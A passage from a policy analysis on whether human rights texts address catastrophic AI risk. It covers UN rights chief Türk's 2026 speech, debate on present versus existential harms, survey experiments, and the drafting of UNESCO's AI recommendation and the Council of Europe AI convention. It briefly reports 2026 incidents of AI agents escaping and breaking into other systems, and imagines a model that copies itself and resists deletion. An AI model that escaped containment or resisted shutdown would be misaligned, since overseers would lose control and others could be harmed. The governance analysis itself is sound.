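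So existential risk seems to have become a priority for Türk between February and September 2026. The July incidents are the most likely reason, since he cited an escape. In June, his office had applied due diligence law to AI without giving loss of control much prominence, which suggests that legal reasoning did not lead it to the concern. Türk used rights language to express a worry that had come from inside the industry.

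The language also softened that worry in places. Farge's Reuters report on the speech, *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*, lists disruptions to services, communications and democratic systems among the risks Turk's office had in mind. Those are serious, but a reader who saw only that list would not guess that the subject was human extinction. Supporters of the dilution claim expect this kind of softening, although here it came from a press office, not a drafting committee.

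### What followed the speech

A week later, on 14 September, Türk sent states and AI companies an open letter that was more specific and more clearly based on rights. According to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), he argued that the few states hosting frontier companies have "a particular obligation" to make them act responsibly. He said those states should require companies to report serious incidents, verify what AI systems can do, and make human rights due diligence compulsory. He named the right to life among the rights at risk. He also wrote of irreversible change that would affect "generations of humanity to come", as quoted in the Jamaica Observer's *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI* (2026).

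Some company leaders took a similar position that week. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower progress where safeguards need time to catch up, outside evaluation of models, and more coordination between companies and between governments. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with the proposal. Türk welcomed it but called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient". Türk's speech probably did not prompt the essay. The escapes had already put the companies under pressure, and an Anthropic researcher had resigned on 8 September, warning publicly that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

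More than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. By November, Türk was again stressing who holds power over the technology. Euronews' *AI being run in a 'medieval' way, says UN rights chief* (2026) reports his warning that an age-old narrative of power lies beneath AI's futuristic appearance. This focus on power is compatible with concern about extinction, since concentrated power makes it easier for a few people to take risks on everyone's behalf. But it leads more naturally to rules on monopoly and data than to rules on containment.

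A speech or an open letter imposes no duty on anyone, and the Human Rights Council cannot bind states either. Before Türk spoke, The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) reported that more than 200 prominent figures had urged governments to reach an agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. There was still no agreement when he spoke.

The quickest way to put his concern into a rights text would be for the Human Rights Committee to state, in another general comment, that the duty to protect life covers the containment of frontier models. It could do this without the consent of the United States or China. The Committee could also question the United States about American AI developers during its regular reviews of how members apply the Covenant. Either step would make it harder for a government to treat the matter as outside human rights law, though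 neither would create a new power.

Actual control would require legislation in the countries that host the developers. Someone must have the power to inspect a model before its release and to stop its training, and the right to life at most obliges the state to create that power. The red lines would also need a better threshold than the one in the speech, which treats an AI as too powerful once it has escaped its testing environment. Regulators would learn that it had crossed that line only after it was out. A usable rule would have to set the limit at something developers can measure earlier, such as a model's success at breaking out of a sealed test system, and require them to stop there.

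## Two other views: present harms should come first, and wording is not what decides

The dilution claim and the carrying claim both assume that a rights-based text should address catastrophic risk if it can. Many rights advocates disagree. They want these texts to protect people whom automated systems already harm, and they worry that catastrophic risk competes for the same attention. Other observers think the argument about language is mostly irrelevant, because a text's scope, its date, and the interests of states and companies determine its content.

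### The case for putting present harms first

The dispute became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, nicknamed "Stochastic Parrots". DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* objected that the harms are "real and present" and come from the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. It urged regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, said "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

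Rights organisations made a similar case that autumn, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners signed an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes it at length. The signatories included Amnesty International, Liberty, Article 19, Privacy International, Access Now and the British and American trade union federations, the TUC and the AFL-CIO. The signatories called the summit a closed event that concentrated too much on remote existential risks, while companies that build frontier systems tried to shape the rules. They pointed instead to workers fired by an algorithm, borrowers profiled by postcode and discredited predictive policing.

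Much of the anger was about who was invited. ARTICLE 19 complained in *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home* that the guest list left very little space for the communities and workers whom AI affects most. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, one of the few civil society representatives to attend, warned in her speech that a handful of companies could entrench their dominance over the economy and social institutions (*Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak*, 2023).

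The signatories did not deny that future risks exist, and wrote that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". They were criticising the agenda of a safety summit, and did not go as far as claiming that catastrophe has little place in a human rights treaty.

The journal *Nature* had gone further in June 2023, in an editorial that urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar* replies that in ordinary risk management, the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a good reply to someone who thinks extinction is too speculative to discuss, but a weaker one to someone who accepts that the risk is real and thinks human rights bodies should spend their limited time on something else.

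### The objection to weighing rights against extinction

AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated systems, raises a deeper objection in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Müller and Spielkamp, September 2025). It takes long-term risks seriously but rejects one way of reasoning about them. Longtermists, who think effects on the far future should dominate decisions, often multiply the probability of an outcome by the value at stake. By that calculation, if extinction would prevent trillions of future lives, even a 1% chance of it outweighs any harm that affects only people alive today. A government could then dismiss a violation of somebody's rights as trivial. Rights exist partly to stop this, since a basic right is supposed to hold even when violating it would benefit others.

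People who hold this view think it is good that rights language resists arguments based on tiny probabilities of enormous harm. Supporters of the dilution claim see this resistance as a defect.

Müller and Spielkamp's argument is stronger against longtermism than against concern about catastrophe in general, because that concern can rest on the rights of people alive today. They also argue that a focus on existential risk suits companies because it does not threaten their business models. That is plausible for voluntary safety research, but much less so for the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, in which the Future of Life Institute and its co-signatories asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

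Müller and Spielkamp's most useful point for drafters is that human rights violations may erode democracy, which may in turn leave a society unable to coordinate against an existential threat. If so, ordinary clauses on surveillance or election manipulation would provide some indirect protection against catastrophe. They acknowledge that the wider argument, that longtermists neglect risks with such complicated causes, needs empirical research.

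### Who has changed position since 2023

Timnit Gebru, who also co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", still considers claims of existential risk overblown, according to Democracy Now!'s October interview *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She sees "regulatory capture" instead, meaning that companies are shaping the rules that should restrain them. She said this after the July incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, so those incidents did not persuade her.

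Amnesty International's priorities had not changed much by the first half of 2026 either. After the February summit in New Delhi, it criticised the harm AI systems were doing to marginalised communities in India. In May, its *Violations in the Shell* (2026) asked states to prohibit standalone generative AI systems that depend on unlawful web scraping, because they invade privacy on a mass scale and reproduce discrimination. Both statements came before the July incidents.

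A government that adopted the reasoning in Amnesty's May proposal could end up banning several of the world's leading chatbots, because Amnesty looked at the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, among others. Few proposals motivated by fear of extinction would go as far. But the ban would depend on where the training data came from, so a developer could comply by licensing its data and still build a model that was just as hard to control. Amnesty's definition also covers only products that companies market to users, which leaves out models still in the laboratory.

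Organised labour has moved more visibly. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the AFL-CIO Tech Institute endorsed a declaration of 33 principles that the Future of Life Institute had helped to organise. The first of the five themes in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) is keeping humans in charge, and its preamble lists civil liberties, privacy and democratic governance among the things that the race to develop AI endangers. The union body did not renounce the 2023 letter, and had no need to, because the declaration covers jobs and corporate power as well as human control. A declaration that broad can attract supporters who would not have joined a campaign about extinction alone.

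Volker Türk, the UN rights chief, made the clearest shift when he took up existential risk in September 2026, but he kept the older concerns too. Katanich reports that Türk also asked governments in the same speech to consider how AI affects employment practices.

Writers on the left were still divided a week later. On 14 September, Futrelle (2026) argued in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (The Nation) that recent reports of AI's destructive power warranted fear and aggressive regulation. The same day, Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (The Intercept) that talk of apocalypse distracts people from data centres and AI weapons.

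### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

The best evidence on distraction comes from three survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people online between February and June 2024: 3,000 Americans for the first study, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. Each treatment group read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, and a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

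The table gives the average effect of the existential-risk headlines compared with no headlines. A dash means that the article reports no such result.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |
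| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |

*\* Not statistically significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple tests.*

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm and did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harm. The 0.42 drop in Study 2 is the only result in the table that suggests distraction. It narrowly missed significance after correction (P = 0.051) and did not reappear in the larger third study. Participants in that study also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

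This is fairly strong evidence that frightening headlines don't make ordinary readers stop caring about bias or job losses. It is weak evidence about institutions, because a reader can worry about two things at once, while a drafting committee has a fixed number of meetings and a funder has a fixed budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human-like, similarly notes that the experiments don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

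The experiments also test the reverse of the dilution claim. Hoes and Gilardi asked whether attention to catastrophe reduces concern about present harms, whereas the dilution claim is that attention to present harms, or the language of rights, reduces concern about catastrophe. One group read only headlines about immediate risks, but the article does not report how those headlines affected concern about existential risk. Somebody could check this in the public data, but the result would still concern headlines about present harms, not a warning about catastrophe written in rights language.

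No published experiment seems to have tested that directly. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, with a test of messages on 1,063 respondents. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern about AI rises when communicators talk about nearby harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. This conflicts with ControlAI's view that only blunt warnings will work, although ControlAI briefs lawmakers and Trippenbach and colleagues studied the public. More concern about AI in general is also not the same as more concern about extinction, since people who fear for their jobs may support retraining schemes and have no opinion on containment.

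Another experiment gives rights language some support. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that readers of stories about harm from AI became more concerned when the victims were identifiable than when they were statistical. Because rights law focuses on particular victims, it might make a distant danger easier to imagine, if someone can describe a believable victim of a catastrophe that has not happened.

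A proper test of dilution would give officials the same warning in different forms, for instance as a plain statement about extinction, as a threat to the right to life, and as one item in a list of rights harms. Researchers would then ask the officials which measures they supported or, better, ask them to draft a clause.

### Scope, dates and interests

The fourth view is that such experiments would tell us little about real texts, because wording rarely decides what those texts contain. Hardly anyone defends this as a general theory. Instead, people make parts of the argument when they explain why a particular law or guideline fell short.

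The simplest part of this argument concerns scope. The Irish Times' *Consequences of making AI central to legal decision making terrifying* (2024) reports a speech by Michael O'Flaherty, the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights, who described the EU's AI Act as a law designed to regulate the market. He called it "good as far as it goes" but saw gaps concerning the private, security and defence sectors. Better wording can't close such gaps, because even a clause that names human extinction will not restrain military systems if the treaty does not apply to them. The Council of Europe's convention, for example, does not apply to national defence.

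O'Flaherty later considered implementation, rather than exclusions, the immediate challenge. The Council of Europe's *The human line*, on a consultation he held in May 2025, quotes him calling the framework built on the convention and the AI Act "robust". The urgent threats identified in the consultation included intrusive profiling, isolation caused by companion chatbots, and "agentic" AI in security settings, which is the closest of them to loss of control.

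Timing also explains some of the drafters' choices. UNESCO adopted its recommendation a year before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the Council of Europe's drafters finished their convention more than two years before the July 2026 incidents. But timing cannot be the whole explanation, because the EU's expert group included self-improving AI in its 2018 draft, when far fewer politicians took the idea seriously, and then shortened the passage.

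Interests explain some drafting choices that timing does not. Nuclear-armed states tried to keep weapons of mass destruction outside the right to life, and industry members of the EU group pressed to remove red lines. However, lobbying can also put catastrophic risk into policy. Müller and Spielkamp point out that a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism, placed an adviser with US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich then became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* complains that political attention in several jurisdictions has focused on speculative future systems, and counts the EU AI Act's provisions on systemic risk as an example. Lobbying therefore does little to explain why a rights-based text omits catastrophic risk unless we know who lobbied and for what.

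A further weakness of the fourth view is that scope and wording are not really independent. A committee with a mandate to protect human rights will tend to invite human rights lawyers, who will tend to look for the harms they know. Defence exclusions also can't explain why texts omit commercial frontier models, which most of them could cover. If a text applies to companies, dates from after 2023 and still omits loss of control, its framing becomes a more likely cause.

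### Five questions that divide the four views

1. **Was the content ever there to be lost?** The dilution claim needs an earlier draft with stronger content. If scope and timing decide, many texts will have had nothing to remove. Someone who puts present harms first might welcome a removal that others would call a loss.

2. **Can rights reasoning handle unlikely mass harm?** Supporters of the carrying claim think so, because states must protect people from foreseeable threats to life. Supporters of the dilution claim expect the reasoning to stall over proportionality and disputed probabilities. Müller and Spielkamp would object to any answer that let a small chance of extinction override the rights of people alive now.

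3. **Do exclusions explain the gaps better than wording?** If they do, catastrophic risk and familiar rights harms should both be missing from the excluded areas, and both should be present elsewhere. A text that covers biased hiring by a company but not loss of control by the same company needs another explanation.

4. **Does the content that survives bind anyone?** Amnesty objected to the voluntary pledges at the New Delhi summit because they are no substitute for enforceable rules, according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism*. The same objection applies to a warning about extinction in a preamble.

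5. **Did the events of 2023 to 2026 change the texts more than their framing did?** The way to find out is to compare rights-based texts with safety texts from the same months. If both began to mention loss of control after Bletchley Park or the July 2026 incidents, events probably mattered more. If the safety texts changed and the rights-based ones did not, framing may have held them back, unless their scope or drafting timetable did.

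## UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, from first draft to adoption

Drafters cut the only mention of catastrophic harm from UNESCO's recommendation before UNESCO sent a draft to governments for comment. Later versions included new clauses that could apply to a catastrophe without mentioning one, such as a clause on irreversible decisions. The drafts show when each change was made but rarely why, so they are limited as evidence about rights language.

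### How UNESCO wrote the recommendation

The work began with a preliminary study by the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST), which advises UNESCO. According to UNESCO's *Estudio preliminar sobre un posible instrumento normativo* (2019), the Executive Board welcomed the study. In November 2019 the member states asked for a recommendation. Every later version cites the study for AI's implications for UNESCO's main fields (education, science, culture, and communication and information), and experts who start from those fields are unlikely to think of extinction first.

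In March 2020 UNESCO's Director-General appointed 24 independent experts. They had a working document, *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), by 10 April and finished the *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020) by 15 May. A consultation that summer produced more than 50,000 comments. The experts then revised their text into the *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), dated 7 September.

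Forty-eight member states and two observers then sent written comments, which UNESCO's secretariat spent January and February 2021 working into a new draft. Delegates from 102 member states negotiated that draft online in April and June. The United States, which was not a member at the time, attended as an observer. The negotiations produced UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), dated 25 June. The member states adopted the recommendation on 23 November 2021, and the official edition is UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

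### What each version contains

The table covers the preamble, the values and principles, and the policy areas on impact assessment and governance, where a clause on catastrophe would fit best.

| Term | May 2020 | September 2020 | June 2021 | November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential | Absent | Describes only the environment, as an "existential necessity" | As in September | As in September |
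| Catastrophic | Research "to avoid catastrophic harms" | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Irreversible | Absent | Absent | Humans decide if the impact is "irreversible or difficult to reverse" | As in June |
| Superintelligence | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Human control | Humans decide whether to "cede control in limited contexts" | As in May | As in May | As in May |
| Shutdown | Absent | Absent, but "termination" is a stage of a system's life | As in September | As in September |
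| Life and death | Absent | "final human determination should apply" | Also "should not be ceded to AI systems" | As in June |

Only one of these terms disappeared during drafting. Superintelligence and shutdown were never in the drafts, and rights language may have discouraged the experts from including them.

The experts did consider the long term. In May they wrote that AI systems could one day challenge people's special sense of experience and consciousness, but that "this is not yet the case". In September they dropped that reassurance and changed "consciousness" to "agency". The passage is about how people understand themselves and has little to do with human survival.

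The experts used their most serious language about nature. The September revision added the word "existential" to describe humanity's dependence on the environment. It also changed a closing provision that had ruled out acts contrary to "concern for life on Earth and beyond" so that it referred to the environment and ecosystems instead. The June 2021 text invokes the precautionary principle, under which a lack of proof is no excuse for running a serious risk, but in the chapter on the environment. It would have been easy to draft a comparable rule for AI that might escape control.

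### How "catastrophic harms" disappeared

In May, the phrase was part of the principle on safety and security. The experts wanted governments to take the lead on safety. They also wanted continuous support for strategic research on the risks of different approaches "to realize long-term AI", so that catastrophic harms could be avoided. They did not define that term but presumably meant systems far more capable than those of 2020.

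By September, UNESCO's experts had moved the research duty to the policy area on governance and removed the terms "long-term AI" and "catastrophic harms". Member states were now to support research on "potential safety and security risks of AI technologies". The June 2021 text extended this duty to businesses.

The revised text no longer mentions catastrophe explicitly, though research on the risks of AI can include research on catastrophe. It is also clearer about who should support the research, which the May sentence did not specify. But a science ministry can now fulfil this duty by paying for work on the reliability of hospital software, and nothing in the wording would prompt an official to consider more serious risks.

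Even the original sentence only called for research and gave nobody the power to stop a dangerous project. A government that followed it fully would have learned more about catastrophic risk but would not have had to act on those findings.

### How the life-and-death clause grew

The May version had no clause on life-and-death decisions. Under its principle on human oversight, people might sometimes "have to share control with AI systems" because this worked better, but humans would decide when to cede control and would keep ultimate responsibility.

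The experts added the clause in September, at the end of a paragraph on how to justify the choice of an AI method: "In scenarios that involve life and death decisions, final human determination should apply." They probably had weapons partly in mind, since they also added "weaponization" to the list of ethical issues in the same draft.

The June 2021 text broadened the clause to cover decisions with an impact that is irreversible or difficult to reverse, and decisions that "may involve" life and death. Its principle on human oversight also included the sentence "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems." The adopted text keeps both the clause and this sentence.

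The drafters strengthened the clause overall, but some of the new words narrow it. "As a rule" allows exceptions without specifying who may make them. The first sentence applies only where people understand a decision to have an irreversible impact, so somebody has to recognise the danger in advance. A developer that believes its model cannot escape has no reason to think the clause applies.

The drafters most likely added the new wording on irreversibility to address familiar rights harms. By June the transparency principle also called for a meaningful explanation when an AI system affects a user in a way that is not temporary or easily reversible. The sentence after the clause on irreversible decisions rejects social scoring and mass surveillance. These passages suggest that the drafters were thinking of something like a deportation or a refused operation. The clause could still cover more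 than they intended, including extinction, which is also irreversible.

It is less clear how far the recommendation applies to military matters. By June, drafters had replaced "weaponization" with "dual use", a term for technology with both civilian and military purposes. The new term describes general-purpose models fairly, but it is a much weaker reference to autonomous weapons. A new phrase in the first paragraph also limits the recommendation to issues within UNESCO's mandate. A defence ministry could therefore argue that the recommendation does not apply on the battlefield, even though the life-and-death clause contains no such exception.

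### What a state would have to do about a system it cannot control

Suppose a company trains a model that copies itself onto servers in several countries and resists attempts to delete it. Under the clause on irreversible decisions, a human should have the final say, but humans have already lost that control. The clause gives governments no guidance on what to do next.

The clause is more useful before control is lost. A government that took it seriously would not connect a model to a power grid or a missile system unless an operator could overrule it, and would test whether the override worked. These precautions would help most with passive loss of control.

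The clause would do much less about the decision to build a dangerous model. If a company's directors decide to train one, humans have made the final determination, so the clause is satisfied even if the decision is reckless and irreversible.

Three less noticed provisions of UNESCO's adopted text would give a government more to work with.

The first is a duty to prevent harm, in the paragraph just before the life-and-death clause. Where harm to human beings or to "society at large" is possible, it calls for a risk assessment and measures to prevent that harm. Because possible harm is enough, a government can act without first settling how likely extinction is. The same paragraph requires that nothing done in the life of an AI system exceed what is necessary for a legitimate aim. The developer therefore has to justify the technology, whereas proportionality usually counts against a ban. The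 provision's weakness is that it sets no standard for the measures and does not say who must take them, so a short questionnaire might be enough.

The recommendation covers an AI system's whole life cycle, starting with research, and states and businesses are both expected to monitor every stage. It therefore applies to models still in the laboratory, whereas the Council of Europe's convention mostly does not.

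Finally, the new wording says that states and public authorities should assess their existing and proposed AI systems and, if adopting a system would violate the state's human rights obligations, "prohibit its use". The September draft included the assessment but not the prohibition. The new wording is firmer than Article 16(4) of the Council of Europe's convention, which requires only an assessment. But the UNESCO provision seems to be about systems that governments themselves adopt, and it applies when a violation "would" result, which is hard to show for an unlikely catastrophe. It also prohibits only use, so it might not cover an escaped model, which may have no user.

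A ministry that is thinking of buying a dangerous system can decline to use it, so the ban passes the test for functional content in that case. It fails the test when a private company is training a frontier model, because a voluntary recommendation gives no regulator the power to enter the company's premises or stop the training.

One provision could increase the risk of a catastrophe. It calls for developers to test systems that may threaten human rights before releasing them, "including in real-world conditions if needed". Such testing is sensible for software that screens job applicants, but real-world testing of a model that might escape could cause the accident the test was meant to prevent.

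### Who asked for the changes

The best account of the negotiations is UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), written by Namibia's delegate, Immolatrix Linda Geingos. It does not identify who proposed the wording on irreversible decisions or on ceding life-and-death decisions to AI, and it does not record any state asking for or opposing a clause on catastrophe.

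This is weak evidence that nobody did. Delegates considered more than 300 amendments in 12 days of consultations between the two sessions, and Geingos describes only some of them, often because a state wanted its position on record. The written comments from the 48 states, read alongside the draft the secretariat prepared from them, would be much better evidence.

In the September draft, the duty to prevent harm covered only human beings, the environment and ecosystems. The approved version also covers harm to communities and "society at large". According to UNESCO's rapporteur, states withdrew their amendments to that paragraph in June and approved it without them. The improvement must therefore have been made in early 2021, when the secretariat was working through the states' comments.

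Several states did press for changes that affect how useful the recommendation would be against a catastrophe:

- Russia proposed the words "on a voluntary basis", and the others accepted them, although several thought they went without saying.
- Russia and Iran objected to protection for whistle-blowers, which survived. A company's own staff may be the first to learn that it has lost control of a model.
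- Singapore worried that sharing code or datasets when human rights are under serious threat could compromise cybersecurity. The provision stayed, but the concern is reasonable for a frontier model, whose code could help someone misuse it.
- Japan wanted to keep open the question of whether AI systems could have legal personality. The others insisted that they should not, in order to uphold human oversight.

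The meeting also turned down some proposals on security. A few states wanted more references to "peace, security and stability", but most others thought the text already covered the subject. Iran and a few others wanted protection against unilateral coercive measures, usually sanctions. The majority considered such measures a matter of international law and security, beyond UNESCO's mandate. Neither proposal was about AI escaping control. Nobody proposed a clause on extinction, but the majority's response to the second proposal suggests how delegates might have answered one.

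A government that began to worry about loss of control in June 2021 would have found it difficult to get an amendment discussed. After the April session had covered only a small part of the text, the chair, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, set a deadline for amendments. He refused to discuss an Iranian amendment that missed it, and later refused to discuss some new Russian ones.

### What the follow-up tools have to cover

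UNESCO promised two tools to help governments apply the recommendation: a readiness assessment of a country, including its laws, infrastructure and education, and an ethical impact assessment of an AI system.

The impact assessment matters more for catastrophic risk. Under the adopted text, it should identify effects on human rights, particularly those of marginalised and vulnerable people, on labour rights and on the environment, along with wider ethical and social implications. Loss of control is not on the list, but the assessment should also identify the "risks of AI systems" in general, so UNESCO or a government could add questions about frontier models without renegotiating the recommendation. They could also add questions to a readiness assessment about whether any public body can inspect such a model or order its developer to switch it off. The recommendation does not require either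 addition.

The negotiations weakened the promise of tools. In the September draft, UNESCO was to help develop a "globally accepted" method of impact assessment. In the adopted text, this became a UNESCO method for "interested" states. Russia wanted to go further and make both tools available only on request. Many other states disagreed, pointing out that developing such methods is part of UNESCO's normal work.

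The impact assessment procedure is also aimed particularly at public authorities, while private companies develop most frontier models. Under the recommendation, businesses should monitor their systems as part of the assessment, but an authority that assesses only what it buys won't assess a frontier model until after its developer has finished training it.

### Whether rights language weakened the text

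The best evidence for the dilution claim is the change to the principle on safety and security between May and September 2020. The May version ended with a reference to research to avoid catastrophic harms. In UNESCO's September draft, the experts replaced that ending with a sentence on how "privacy-protective data access frameworks" would make AI safe and secure. Privacy, a familiar rights concern, thus took the place of catastrophe in the only principle devoted to safety. The experts also expanded the human rights content elsewhere in that revision, for example by adding the two main UN human rights covenants to the preamble.

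That pattern fits the dilution claim, but the same revision also contains evidence against it. In September the experts added both the life-and-death clause and the duty to prevent harm, which offer more protection than a request for research. The May version had also combined the two concerns, with a request for safety standards in line with human rights law just before the sentence on catastrophic harms.

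The experts gave no reason for the cut. They may have dropped the sentence because "long-term AI" was obscure, or because commenters found it far-fetched. The consultation comments, including any from organisations that work on existential risk, are the most likely place to find the reason. A year earlier, the EU's expert group had also shortened its passage on long-term risk after a public consultation. Two cases are too few to show that consultations have this effect, but in both the experts weakened the text on long-term risk themselves, without waiting for governments to object.

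The loss of two provisions on international cooperation may have mattered more for frontier AI than the loss of a phrase. UNESCO's May version called for international agreements to reduce and redress harm caused in one country by a company based in another. For most countries, frontier AI developers are foreign companies. By September, the draft mentioned only the "possibility" of cross-border redress. The September draft also asked states to develop an international legal framework on AI, mainly to encourage cooperation, but by June 2021 this request was gone from the chapter on international cooperation.

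Rights language probably did not cause either change, since remedies for harm are a central concern of human rights law. Some states' reluctance to harmonise legal norms on AI may better explain the second. According to the rapporteur's report, they objected to a passage in the preamble about harmonisation because no international body had a mandate for it and a variety of national rules might be an advantage. These states would have had little enthusiasm for a shared legal framework.

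## The Council of Europe AI convention, from feasibility study to treaty

While UNESCO's member states were dropping their request for an international legal framework on AI, the Council of Europe was already preparing one. Its convention does not mention catastrophe, extinction or loss of control, and there is no sign that any earlier version did. But the drafters weakened or removed several provisions that could have applied to a catastrophic system, some of them in the last three months of negotiation.

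### How much of the drafting is public

The Committee of Ministers, through which the Council's member governments take decisions, set up an expert body in September 2019 to find out whether a treaty on AI was feasible. This body, the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), published a feasibility study in December 2020 and a paper on the treaty's possible elements a year later. Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), negotiated the text at ten plenary meetings between April 2022 and March 2024. The ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024, together with an explanatory report.

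CAI published four drafts but kept governments' positions secret. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vladislava Stoyanova, a legal scholar at Lund University, compared those drafts with the feasibility study and the final text. When she asked CAI's secretariat for more, it replied that the preparatory works were not public. The Council has handled treaties this way since the 1960s, when its ministers refused to publish negotiating records and offered explanatory reports instead.

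The drafts therefore show when the wording changed, but rarely who wanted the change. The first draft is a partial exception because, according to Stoyanova, the campaign group Statewatch has published some governments' comments on it.

### What each version contained

| Version | Named content | Functional content |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility study, December 2020 | None reported | Proposed principles of human control and technical robustness |
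| "Possible elements" paper, December 2021 | None reported | A category of "unacceptable risk" |
| First draft, June 2022 | None reported | Bans for unacceptable risk, supervisory authorities, direct application to companies |
| Second draft, January 2023 | None reported | Direct application to companies, but no risk levels |
| Third draft, July 2023 | None reported | Duties on states only, with unspecified "oversight mechanisms" |
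| Fourth draft, December 2023 | None | Risk management, "mechanisms for a moratorium or ban", duties on health and safety |
| Treaty, May 2024 | None | Risk management, a duty to assess the need for a ban |
| Explanatory report, May 2024 | None | Advice on constraints that an AI system cannot override |

"None reported" means that neither Stoyanova nor *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*, which summarises the 2021 paper, mentions any. This is weak evidence about the feasibility study, because Stoyanova does not discuss catastrophic risk and could have left out a brief reference to it. It is better evidence about the drafts, because she closely examines their provisions on scope, risk levels and bans, where a clause on catastrophe would most likely have appeared.

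CAHAI did notice part of what makes catastrophe hard for rights law to address. Its study listed harm to society as a whole among the gaps a treaty should fill, and Stoyanova describes such harm as going beyond a body of law concerned with identifiable individuals. But the societal harm CAHAI had in mind was to elections and democratic institutions. The study also listed the cross-border nature of AI harm as a gap, mainly because a lack of common norms would hinder trade and mutual trust.

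The study also considered how general the treaty should be. A framework convention sets out broad principles and leaves states to work out the details. It would avoid detailed duties that might be premature and rigid rules that could obstruct innovation, and more states would be willing to join. The ministers later asked CAI for a framework convention. That made a detailed clause on escaped models unlikely from the start, although a framework convention can still name a danger, as the UN's climate convention does.

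### What disappeared before the end of 2023

The June 2022 draft had the strongest provisions on bans of any version. It set three levels of risk, the lowest covering "significant" risks. States were to ban a system fully or partly if it posed an unacceptable risk that no other measure could reduce, and to ban certain other systems outright. National supervisory authorities would oversee compliance through a procedure that could end in a ban. The treaty would apply to companies as well as public bodies.

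A clause like this comes close to passing the test for functional content, because it identifies a body and a step that body could take before any harm occurred. It is less clear that a frontier model would have counted as an unacceptable risk. Nothing in Stoyanova's account suggests that the drafters had such models in mind, and OpenAI did not launch ChatGPT until five months later.

By January 2023 the draft no longer included the risk levels or the procedure for bans. In July 2023 CAI removed the treaty's direct application to companies and replaced the supervisory "authorities" with "oversight mechanisms", a vaguer term that lets a state decide what role those mechanisms will play.

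The July draft also dropped familiar rights protections. The first draft gave people affected by AI a right to see the relevant records and a right to human review, but the treaty includes neither as a right.

### The last three months of negotiation

The changes between December 2023 and March 2024 are especially informative because by then the drafters knew that governments were worried about catastrophic harm from AI. *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Rotenberg, 2025) reproduces the treaty and its explanatory report, which cites the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 as an inspiration for the negotiations. That declaration warned that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. The drafters also took into account the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI, which asks developers to consider biological and nuclear risks and the risk of models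 copying themselves.

None of these warnings appears in the treaty. Instead, most of the provisions that might have helped against a catastrophe became weaker, as a comparison with the Council of Europe's December draft shows:

| Subject | December 2023 draft | Treaty | What remains elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans | States put "mechanisms" in place for a ban or other measures | States "assess the need" for a ban or other measures | Advice on when to consider a ban |
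| Weighing risks | Severity, duration and reversibility | Severity and probability | The explanatory report calls duration and reversibility "very important" |
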